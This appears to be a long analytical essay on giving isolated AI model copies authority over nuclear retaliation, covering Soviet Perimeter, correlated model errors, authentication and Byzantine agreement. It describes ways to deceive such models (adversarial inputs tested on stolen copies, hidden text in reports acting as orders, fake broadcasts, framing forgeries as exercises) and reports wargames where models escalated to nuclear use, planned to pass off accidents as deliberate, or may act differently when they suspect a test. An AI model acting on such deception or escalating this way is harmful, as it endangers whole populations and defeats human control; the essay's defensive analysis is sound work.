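The Soviet designers of Perimeter required more than a loss of communications before a launch. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Soviet strategic forces physically could not carry out a launch order in normal peacetime operation. The leadership first had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for an order and gave conditional authority to a reserve command post. That post could order a launch if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter's special missiles could then transmit the order directly to the silos.

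Podvig writes that Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but that the system never operated in it. Somebody would still have had to assess the situation, though it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had. He thinks the basic procedure probably survives in Russia today. Popular accounts, however, often describe a machine that would have worked by itself. In a Wired story quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system lay half-dormant until an official switched it on in a crisis, then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors and worked through four if/then steps.

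As a rule, this amounts to three conditions that must all hold, and they would cost a third party very different amounts.

| Condition | How it might be met by mistake | What a third party would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prior activation | Leaders respond to a false alarm | Wait for a crisis or provoke one |
| Signs of nuclear explosions | Detectors fail together, as two did in 1965 | Explode a nuclear weapon or tamper with several detectors |
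| Lost contact with the leadership and General Staff | Supposedly separate lines share a fault, as in 1961 | Cut or jam every link, including the backups |

Most of the protection comes from the requirement to detect explosions. Podvig adds that Soviet leaders might not have responded even to one real detonation, since they could have taken it for an accident. A third party with a single bomb might therefore have failed to provoke human officers but succeeded in triggering a machine that required only one explosion. The conditions also overlap, because a bomb near the central command post could both register as an explosion and cut communications.

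Keeping the system off until the leadership activates it protects mainly against accidents. Suppose one week in 50 is a crisis, and the leadership activates the system in half of crisis weeks but only one calm week in 1,000. The system is then active about 1.1% of the time, so an accident that is equally likely in any week is about 90 times less likely to trigger it than if it were always active. But about 91% of the active weeks fall in crises. If C waits for a crisis before acting, there is a 50% chance that the system is active, so the protection against C is a factor of two rather than 90.

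The automatic mode that Soviet officials discussed would have included a notice to the adversary, to discourage a decapitation strike. C could use the same notice to decide when to act. C might also be able to cause the activation. The preliminary command was not a launch order and, in Podvig's judgement, the threshold for issuing it was not prohibitively high, so leaders who would never launch on a doubtful alarm might well activate the system as a precaution.

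Checks can also weaken in a crisis. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown in New Jersey reported a missile about to land near Tampa. They had confused a test tape with a satellite coming over the horizon. Overlapping radars that could have corrected the mistake were not operating, and the facility that normally warned the operators about satellites had other work because of the crisis, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. The alarm ended after the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

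If A expected any war to follow a long crisis, it could keep its copies inactive in peacetime, as the Soviet Union did, but they then couldn't retaliate against a surprise attack. Switching them off after a crisis is harder, because a copy that has lost contact won't receive word that the crisis has ended. A could make each activation expire after seven days unless a signed message renews it. A copy cut off on the third day would then be dangerous for four more days instead of indefinitely, and C would have to complete its deception in that time. B could cut the links, wait for the activation to expire and then attack, but a week of jamming would give A's leaders plenty of warning.

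## How AI copies could be deceived together

A forgery that deceives one of A's five copies will probably deceive the others too, because all five have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to its inputs. Given the same instructions and evidence, the copies reach the same conclusion, apart from any randomness in how they generate answers. Five submarine captains trained at the same academy would have some habits in common, but they would probably not share every blind spot.

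Suppose a forgery has a 1 in 100 chance of convincing any one copy. Suppose also that the copies can still reach each other and retaliate only if three of the five agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵

or about 1 in 100,000. If all five receive the same forgery and respond identically, the majority is wrong one time in 100, as often as a single copy would be. This is a common-mode failure, like the telephone lines of 1961 that all ran through one relay station.

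The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Share of a copy's errors that all five make together | The majority is wrong | At least one copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 1 in 9,000 | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Half | 1 in 200 | 3.0% |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1.0% |

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of voting. If the copies share only one error in ten, the majority is wrong roughly 100 times as often as it would be if their errors were independent.

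Isolated copies can't vote, however, so C needs to deceive only one of them. Identical copies are safer in this respect, because if the five sites ran five different models, C could target the one that was easiest to deceive. But when a forgery does work on identical copies, all five may strike at once. B would then suffer more damage and be less likely to believe that the attack was a malfunction.

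A could instead put several different models at each site and require most of them to agree. The vote would still work if the site were cut off, because it needs no outside links. It would help less if the different models often made the same mistakes.

### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on ordinary questions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another set, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A would presumably want the most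 accurate models available, whose errors are also the most likely to match.

Company names are a poor guide to whether AI models are independent of each other. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this agreement may arise because a wrong answer is tempting, to people as well as to models, and have little to do with how the models were built. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was not always the majority's answer. A competent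 forger would try to produce this kind of tempting wrong answer.

Retraining the same model would not help A much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. If each of two models is wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

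p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each model is wrong 1% of the time, both models in the retrained pair would be wrong together about 1 time in 260, and two different models about 1 time in 400. By comparison, identical copies would both be wrong 1 time in 100, and independent models 1 time in 10,000. The first two figures are rough, because the correlations behind them come from tasks where errors are probably much more common than 1%.

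Mixing models helps, but far less than it would if their errors were independent. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models on 500 calculation problems, and took this as a reason to combine them, since no two failed on exactly the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which reviews the evidence for software, cites one experiment in which a vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half the gain expected from independent errors. The paper also warns that an input designed to get past one model may get past others.

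A single copy could also interpret the evidence in several ways. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), a model interpreted a question in three ways, answered each version and took the majority answer. This consistently improved accuracy on yes-or-no questions and often beat asking three different models. An isolated copy could consider whether B attacked, whether someone is trying to make it think so, and whether its own equipment has failed. Copies with different histories might also notice different oddities, since each could compare new readings with its own sensors' usual behavior, but this is a guess. Separate sensors would probably make the copies' judgments more independent than either method would, because rephrasing a question does not help if every version relies on the same falsified reading.

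### Ways to mislead a model

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models cannot determine on their own what is true or whether important context is missing. A copy can therefore be deceived in several ways.

One method is to make small changes to an image or a sensor record, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, that cause a model to misclassify it. With a stolen copy of the model, C could test altered inputs without alerting anyone. If one in 1,000 would deceive the model, C would have a 63% chance of finding one that works in 1,000 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. That input should also deceive every identical copy that receives it.

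C could also use false navigation signals. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position and the time from faint radio signals, and a stronger false signal can replace them. A copy at a fixed site does not need its position, but it needs the time because its trigger includes 24 hours of silence. If it took the time from satellites, C might make it register a full day after only a few hours. A clock inside the site would prevent this.

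Fabricated recordings and news could deceive a copy that listens to public broadcasts, as the British submarine captain does. A false bulletin announcing an attack by B might be much easier for C to fake than a convincing radar track. A could have the copy use broadcasts only as evidence that A still exists, never as evidence of an attack. C could then use fake broadcasts to delay retaliation but not to cause it.

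Another weakness of language models is that they receive both instructions and information as text, so a sentence hidden in a report can work as an order. NORAD's filler message had a similar fault because it used the same format as real attack warnings. A could limit the damage by having the model that reads reports only fill in a few fixed fields, such as the number of explosions, which an ordinary program then compares with the trigger. Hidden text could still make the model enter a false number, but it could not order a strike directly.

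C may be able to sway A's system through wording alone, without falsifying a fact. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same fictional crisis, with the same nine rounds of history, and changed only the language. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). The benchmark also cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. C could not choose the language of A's instructions, but it could test different wordings of a planted report on a stolen copy of the system.

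Developers normally fix a model when someone finds a new way to deceive it. An isolated copy can't receive the fix, so a weakness found a week after contact fails will remain until A reaches the copy again.

### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with eight fictional nations. In each run, one language model controlled all eight for 14 turns, each representing a day. The nations could choose among 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

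GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version without the additional training to follow instructions and avoid harm. No model showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks, and some games escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not predict.

These models are now several generations old, but the experiment is still relevant because every nation in a game ran on the same weights, as A's copies would. However, Rivera and colleagues ran no games that mixed different models, so their results cannot show whether sharing a model made the nations escalate together.

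Newer models used nuclear weapons much more readily in a different game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

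At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games. The only exception was the game where GPT-5.2 played itself. In 76% of the games, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear strike. No player chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time according to Payne's main text, or 14% according to a table in his appendix.

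GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, such as a threat to the regime, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He suspects that training the model to give restrained answers set a high threshold for escalation but did not rule it out, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

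If the result holds more generally, a model that seemed cautious in tests without time pressure might be much less cautious after being cut off for 23 hours. A's copy has a deadline by design, and C can start the countdown by cutting the link.

### Why the 95% figure needs care

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough territorial lead won the game. The models saw descriptions of the actions without their numerical values, but they could see who was gaining ground. The high rate of nuclear use may therefore partly reflect models inferring that escalation helped them win. By contrast, a copy deciding whether an attack has happened gains no territory by striking.

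The game also included random accidents, which replaced a player's nuclear-level action with one one to three steps more extreme. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate a crisis. The 21 games had 46 accidents, which caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique adds that Payne's totals for each model include the accidents, and that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or worse in at most 11% of its actions.

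Another problem with the 95% figure is that it counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike. Two of the higher steps are threats to attack cities, so a player could reach the tactical level without firing anything. The sample is also small, and newer models have replaced all three. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* notes that the study had not been peer-reviewed.

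These objections weaken the claim that AI models readily use nuclear weapons. They do less to explain why deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior, since the scoring and the accidents were present both with and without deadlines.

### The missing false flag

No published crisis simulation with AI models appears to have included a third party that forges evidence or stages a false-flag attack. In Rivera and colleagues' invasion and cyberattack scenarios, one nation really had attacked another, and everyone knew who the attacker was. Payne's games had only two players.

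Payne's First Strike scenario comes closest to planted intelligence. It tells a player that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. The published prompt has no separate versions for the two sides, so both presumably received the same warning before either had acted. This resembles Johnson's double-sided attack, with the game's designer acting as the third party.

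The models reacted very differently. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, reasoning that its time to act was running out. In another game, against Gemini, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It explained that its confidence in the intelligence it had was only "moderate with significant gaps", and that acting on flawed information could cause the war it was trying to prevent.

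Claude's caution is encouraging, but it depended on a hint, the phrase about gaps, which comes from a separate description of the country that Payne had written for all the games. In the scenario itself, the agencies report "with high confidence". C would not include such a warning in a forgery, but A could put one in its copies' permanent instructions, where it would be harder for C to remove.

The accidents also provide some indirect evidence. When one happened, the other model saw its opponent escalate and could not tell that this was unintended. A false flag would create a similar mistake. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents by letting the other side believe they were deliberate. But the escalation still came from the opponent, so the games could not test whether a model would consider that a third party was responsible.

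Real crises involve more parties, and models seem to handle that less well. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) asked models about the Middle East conflict of early 2026 at 11 points in its first days, giving them only the news available at each point. The models often reasoned well about incentives and material limits. They were less reliable in ambiguous political situations with many actors, and a catalytic war would be one.

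None of these studies can therefore be used to estimate s, the chance that a forgery makes a copy strike, or how often copies would fall for the same forgery. Researchers could estimate both by giving an isolated model either real or forged signs of attack, mentioning the possibility of a third party in only half the runs, and recording when it retaliates. With about 50 runs per design, they could usually distinguish a design that forgeries deceive 15% of the time from one they deceive 40% of the time.

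### A copy that suspects a test

If A tests its copies often, they will have good reason to doubt that any attack they see is real. Suppose A stages 1,000 realistic attacks a year, and the chance of a real one is 1 in 200 each year. A copy that knows these numbers should expect 200,000 staged attacks for every real one. To think a real attack even as likely as a test, it would need evidence that is 200,000 times as likely to appear in a real attack as in a test, and a good test is designed so that the copy can't find such evidence.

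This would weaken deterrence. If a copy that would otherwise answer 95% of real attacks dismissed half of them as tests, r would fall to 0.475. In the earlier example where the copies could do 200 in damage, B held back only if r was above 0.5.

The suspicion could also make a copy more willing to strike, if it concludes that nothing real is at stake. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* provides a little evidence for this. Several of its models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. If C could make a forged attack look like an exercise, it might avoid the reluctance that a more realistic forgery would trigger.

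Experiments have the same difficulty. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation, but nobody knows whether the models believed this. Payne's experiment looked much more like a game, with fictional states and numbered turns. In both cases, the models may have behaved differently than they would with real weapons.

A staged attack also looks the same to the copy as a forgery by C, because both are false evidence that B has attacked. If A rewards a copy for holding back in every test, the copy may learn never to retaliate. To prevent this, A would have to include tests in which the copy should retaliate, and make them indistinguishable from real attacks. A could secretly disconnect the copy's means of retaliation during tests, but if the copy learns that this happens, it has another reason to think that striking is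 harmless.

### What an AI delegate might do better

An AI copy does not get tired or stressed, and it has no career to protect. It would not have private inclinations like General LeMay's unless training had given it some. It can examine every sensor record in the time an officer needs to read one screen.

An AI system's largest advantage is that it can be tested so often. Payne notes that models can play thousands of games, far more than human players could. If A tried 30,000 staged deceptions on a copy and none worked, A could be 95% confident that such deceptions succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts. No officer could go through that many surprise exercises. Because the copies share weights, testing one largely tests all five, and one repair fixes them all while they are still in contact. However, the one-in-10,000 figure covers only the kinds of deception that A thought of, and C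 will look for one that A missed.

A can also give its copies a fixed standard of proof, such as 90% confidence and a signal from the protected sensor. But a language model might not keep to it. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 noted that time pressure could bias it towards the worst interpretation, and six turns later it chose a large nuclear attack. Gemini noted that an opponent's repeated empty threats might hide a real strike, but still predicted that none was coming. An ordinary program should therefore enforce the standard, and the model should supply only some of the evidence.

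The LessWrong critique suggests letting AI systems stop an escalation but never start one. In A's case, an ordinary program would apply the rule that requires the protected sensor and either exposed one, and the model could only object. Deceiving the model alone could therefore never cause a strike. By the earlier figures, a copy using this rule would respond to 95% of real attacks and trigger falsely about once in 400,000 weeks. If the model caught half of the false triggers and wrongly objected to 5% of real attacks, the copy would trigger falsely about once in 800,000 weeks and respond to about 90% of real attacks. B would then also have a reason to deceive the model, since a false objection would prevent retaliation.

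## Authenticating orders, messages and sensor readings

If C could forge orders from A to a copy of the model, it would not need to deceive the model. Suppose A keeps its copies inactive in peacetime and activates one in a crisis with the order "Copy 3 is active for seven days". If C can forge that order, it can make the copy dangerous in peacetime. B would rather forge an order to stand down, to remove the threat of retaliation before an attack.

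Authentication means checking that a message came from the claimed sender and that nobody altered it. The methods are mature and work well while A and its copies are in contact, but less well once a copy is cut off. They also can't detect when a genuine sensor is recording a staged event.

### Codes made with a shared key

A and Copy 3 can share a secret key before the copy goes to its site. A runs the order and the key through a fixed calculation that produces a short string, called the message authentication code. A sends this string with the order. Copy 3 repeats the calculation and rejects the order if its result differs from the string it received. Unlike NORAD's error-checking codes, this code requires a secret key.

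*A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, by Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the smallest possible case. Its example uses instructions to buy or sell a stock, but orders to a copy work the same way. A and the copy toss two coins in advance and keep the results secret. One coin decides whether a genuine "activate" carries the tag High or Low, and the other decides the same for "stand down". A forger who has seen no orders has an even chance of guessing the right tag. If he intercepts "activate, High", he learns only the first coin's result, so he still has only an even chance of replacing the order with a valid "stand down".

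More possible keys make forgery harder. If there are E of them, and the forger has unlimited computing power, no scheme can guarantee to keep his chance of success below

1 / √E

With two coins, E is 4 and the chance is one half. The Data Encryption Standard, the usual American cipher of the time, had 2^56 keys, so the best possible guarantee was a chance of about 1 in 270 million. In practice it protected messages far better than that, because nobody could feasibly work out the key from an intercepted message. That kind of protection can fail over time, and computers broke the cipher about ten years later.

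Codes of the coin-tossing kind never weaken in this way, but they use up fresh key with every message. The amount is small by today's standards, though Simmons considered it very large in the 1980s. A needs at least 256 bits (32 bytes) of key per message to guarantee that a forger's chance of success is no better than 1 in 2^128. An hourly heartbeat for ten years would take 87,600 messages and about 2.8 megabytes of key, which A could load into each copy beforehand.

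With any shared key, the receiver can do everything the sender can. If all five copies hold the same key and C captures one copy, C can give orders to the other four. A separate key for each copy would prevent that. The US military protocol that Simmons describes used sealed packets with matching contents at both ends. The sender opened his packet, added the secret suffix inside to the message and encrypted both together. The receiver decrypted the message and opened his own packet to check that the suffixes matched. An unopened packet was good evidence that its holder could not have written the message. A key in a computer's memory has no seal, and a thief can copy it without removing the original.

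### Signatures

In a digital signature scheme, A signs orders with a private key that it never shares, and the copies check the signatures with a public key. Nobody can feasibly calculate the private key from the public one. If C captures a copy, it finds only the public key and cannot sign orders as A. If A requires signatures from three of five officials, one stolen key is not enough to forge an order.

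Signatures also help settle disputes. With a shared key, A could deny an order it had sent, since the copy could have written it. With a signature, investigators could show that somebody used A's private key on that exact text, but not that this person had the authority or a good reason to do so. If C frightens A's leaders with a false alarm and they activate the copies, the order will pass every check.

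### Old orders that are still genuine

A's signature on an order stays valid after the order has been used, so C could record the activation order during one crisis and send it again a year later. *Another Look at Authentication*, a 1987 paper on packet radio, calls this a playback attack, though it is now usually called a replay attack. A can add three things to an order to prevent it.

| Addition | What Copy 3 checks | What it prevents | What remains possible |
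|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | The number is higher than any it has already accepted | Using the same order twice | Delivering an intercepted order late |
| Timestamp | The order is no more than ten minutes old | Late delivery | Exploiting errors in the copy's clock |
| Challenge | The order contains a random number that the copy has just sent to A | Replay and late delivery, without relying on a clock | Blocking the exchange, or finding the copy when it transmits |

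Suppose the last order that Copy 3 accepted was number 41. C intercepts number 42, the activation order, during a crisis in March and delivers it in June. If nothing with a higher number has got through, the counter alone will not stop it. The wording makes this worse, because "active for seven days" would start a new week in June. A should give a fixed end date instead. A better order would pass through these steps:

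1. A writes: "Order 42, for Copy 3, sent at 09:00 on 1 March. Active until 09:00 on 8 March."
2. A signs the whole text, including the number and the times.
3. Copy 3 checks the signature and confirms that the order is addressed to it.
4. It checks that 42 is higher than the last number it accepted, and that the order is no more than ten minutes old.
5. An ordinary program, separate from the model, activates the copy and sets the end date.

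A challenge gives better proof that an order is fresh, but it needs two-way communication, so it does not suit a copy that hides by never transmitting, as a British submarine does.

These checks apply only to messages that arrive. If C blocks an order to stand down, the copy has nothing to check, and silence alone doesn't show whether an order was blocked or never sent. Message counters help a little once a later message gets through. If a copy receives number 41 and then number 43, the gap shows that it missed a message.

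### Keys in a copy that nobody can reach

Most systems, including the monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, deal with a stolen key by cancelling it and issuing another. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), data centres fetch each station's certificate, which links its identity to its public key, and lists of cancelled certificates show which are still valid. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a command that changes a station's keys remotely. Fetching certificates and changing keys remotely both require a working communications link.

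Suppose Copy 3 loses contact on Sunday, C steals A's signing key on Monday, and A cancels the key on Tuesday. Copy 3 will still accept orders signed with that key because the cancellation can't reach it. If C cut the links itself, it may also be able to let its own messages through while blocking A's.

A could make its signing key expire after 30 days, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. But on day 31, Copy 3 would also reject a genuine order to stand down, and if it still had authority to retaliate, nobody could stop it. The copy's authority should therefore expire before the keys used to cancel it.

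C could also capture Copy 4 and use its key to sign a false report that B has attacked. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia design for monitoring equipment that partly addresses this. Each device signs its data at the source, numbers its messages and sits in an enclosure that destroys the private key if it detects tampering. This makes it hard for C to remove the key, but C might instead leave the enclosure shut and change what reaches the device from outside. A fault in the tamper detector could also leave an uncaptured copy unable to sign anything.

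Timestamps also become less reliable as clocks drift. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) note in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* that no two clocks run at exactly the same rate, so they keep drifting further apart unless something resets them. If Copy 3's clock gains 20 seconds in every million, it will be about ten and a half minutes fast after a year, and the copy will reject even an order that arrives instantly. If the clock loses time at that rate, the copy will by then accept orders that are 20 minutes old. A could allow a wider margin over time, but that would give C longer to deliver an intercepted order.

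### Signatures and quantum computers

Most signatures in use today depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. With such a computer, C could calculate A's private key from A's public key, without stealing anything. No such computer exists yet, but a copy may have to rely on its keys for many years.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first replacement standards in August 2024, including two for signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies on hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint. NIST finished its transition plan on 27 October 2026. It will discourage the quantum-vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, as reported in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face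 2030 Deadlines*. The most sensitive federal systems must adopt resistant signatures by the end of 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026). Similar transitions in the past took 10 to 20 years.

The schedule may already be too slow. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures*, an article promoting a company's signature products, reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed. The details are not public. The article also quotes American agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat", and acknowledges that nobody has publicly broken the signatures in common use.

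Quantum-resistant signatures are longer, so they take more time to transmit if a hidden copy has only a slow radio link. The sizes below come from Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*, and the link speed of 100 bits per second is an assumption.

| Signature | Status in mid-2026 | Size in bytes | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | In wide use, vulnerable to quantum computers | 64 | 5 seconds |
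| FN-DSA-512 | Resistant, draft standard awaited | 666 | 53 seconds |
| ML-DSA-44 | Resistant, standardised | 2,420 | 3.2 minutes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Resistant, standardised | 7,856 | 10.5 minutes |

With the last of these, an order would be too old under the ten-minute rule by the time it fully arrived. Smaller signatures may become available, but not soon. NIST is examining nine more candidates in a round that should last about two years (Smith, 2026, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*). Cloudflare expects none of them to be ready in time for the main transition.

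A can't update a copy it can't reach, so it has to choose its authentication methods before contact fails. It could sign every order with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and have the copies require both signatures, since a discovery that breaks one would probably leave the other intact. For heartbeats, a shared key may be better. According to MeriTalk, NIST believes that its approved shared-key methods of at least 128-bit strength already meet its lowest level of quantum resistance, so they mostly don't need replacing.

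### One traitor among the copies

While the copies are in contact, they can exchange orders and reports. If C has captured one, that copy can send different messages to Copy 1 and Copy 2. Lamport and his co-authors, computer scientists at SRI International, worked out when the honest participants can still agree. They imagined a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. Some of them may be traitors, possibly including the commander. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

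Without signatures, coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. Three generals therefore cannot cope with even one traitor, and the reason is visible in what Lieutenant 1 hears in two different situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and claims that his order was to retreat.
- The commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order.

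Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from Lieutenant 2, whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 2. He must attack if the commander is loyal, and because he can't tell the two cases apart, he must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey the traitorous commander's order to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

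The general rule follows by contradiction. If 3m generals could cope with m traitors, three generals could each simulate m of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues warn against trusting informal arguments about this type of problem and cite an earlier paper for a rigorous proof of the three-general case.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant hears the true order from him and from the other loyal lieutenant, which outvotes the traitor. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision. With this method, A's five copies could tolerate one captured copy, but tolerating two would take seven copies.

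Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer misreport the commander's order, because he would need the commander's signature on the false version. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants discover this when they exchange them, and both follow a rule fixed in advance, such as retreating. Three generals can now cope with one traitor, and larger groups with any number. Reaching agreement takes time, however, since with m traitors an order may have to pass through a chain of m + 1 messages before everyone can be sure.

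In these procedures, a lieutenant who receives no order retreats by default. If A made attacking the default, a traitor could cause an attack by keeping quiet. The loyal generals must also be able to reach each other without going through traitors, so an isolated copy gets no benefit from these procedures.

The copies can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system in which several computing sites take data from a radar. If the radar is faulty, their method guarantees only that all the sites use the same faulty value. They recommend using several radars as well as several computers. In their mathematics, only participants that break the rules count as traitors, so copies that follow the rules can all be misled by the same evidence without any of them counting as a traitor.

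### Sensors in a rival's country

In the early 1970s, Sandia had to authenticate data from seismic stations that the United States wanted to place in the Soviet Union to check compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union might replace the record of a test with one that showed no test, and the United States might use the stations to send out other information. Encrypting everything would have prevented forgery, but the Soviet Union would not have accepted a station whose messages it couldn't read.

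Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise in 1972. The station sent its data unencrypted, followed by a short encrypted code calculated from all the data. The monitor then gave the host the key so the host could check that the code contained nothing else. The host could not forge data, nor could the monitor hide a message in the code, without breaking the cipher. Changing the key for every block of data reduced the host's wait to about the time of a satellite round trip.

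With public-key cryptography, the host no longer had to wait to read the messages. The monitor would put a private key in the borehole with the sensors, where tampering would destroy it, and give the host the matching key. The host could use that key to read every message before passing it on, but not to forge one. Each message also carried the station's number, the date and a message number to guard against replay of old messages.

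This still left the monitor able to forge records. If the United States accused the Soviet Union of a test and produced a signed record, the Soviet Union could reply that the Americans had signed it themselves. Sandia responded by chaining together signing equipment from the host, the monitor and one or more outside parties, each of which kept its own private key secret. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* concludes that an undetectable forgery would then require all the parties to cooperate.

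The host was right to worry about hidden messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) showed that some signature methods allow many valid signatures for the same text, so a signer can pass on information by choosing between them. The host sees only a valid signature. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to a 1978 plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Early versions of the channel could hide only a couple of bits, while later ones could hide a couple of hundred.

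Some of this history is uncertain. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), the National Security Agency thought the method sound in theory but easy to prevent in practice, and a reader familiar with the missiles of the period doubted Simmons's account of the background. The principle is still relevant to A, because if C had helped make A's signing equipment, C might secretly learn from valid heartbeats which copies were active.

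### Genuine readings of staged events

A signed reading proves which sensor produced it and that nobody has changed it since. Sandia's solution explicitly assumed that the only opportunities for deception lay in the data. If C lit a fire under a thermometer, the thermometer would sign an accurate temperature. A large conventional explosion near a seismometer would produce a genuine record of the ground shaking, and the copy would have to decide what had caused it.

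Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates two easily confused meanings of "authentication". The first is confidence that the equipment reports accurately on the place it monitors. Signatures provide only the second, which is assurance that the data came from that equipment, in the right period, and was not altered.

The test-ban monitoring system therefore uses other checks as well as signatures. Its data centre excludes data with an invalid signature when it looks for explosions. Sandia National Laboratories also list a geophysical check, in which analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background readings and compare its signals with the rest of the network. Switches report when somebody opens an equipment cabinet. An isolated copy of this system could still check signatures, but it would have no network for the comparison that might expose a staged event.

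Signing is still worthwhile, because altering data is often easier than staging an event. GCN (2021), an American publication on government technology, reported that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. How much signing helps A depends on how many of C's options it removes. In the earlier example, two alarms from sensors within C's reach justified only 15% confidence in an attack. If signatures stopped nine in ten of C's forgeries, that confidence would rise to 64%. Signatures would have to stop about 98% of the forgeries for confidence to reach the 90% that A required before a strike.

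### Which copy, and which model

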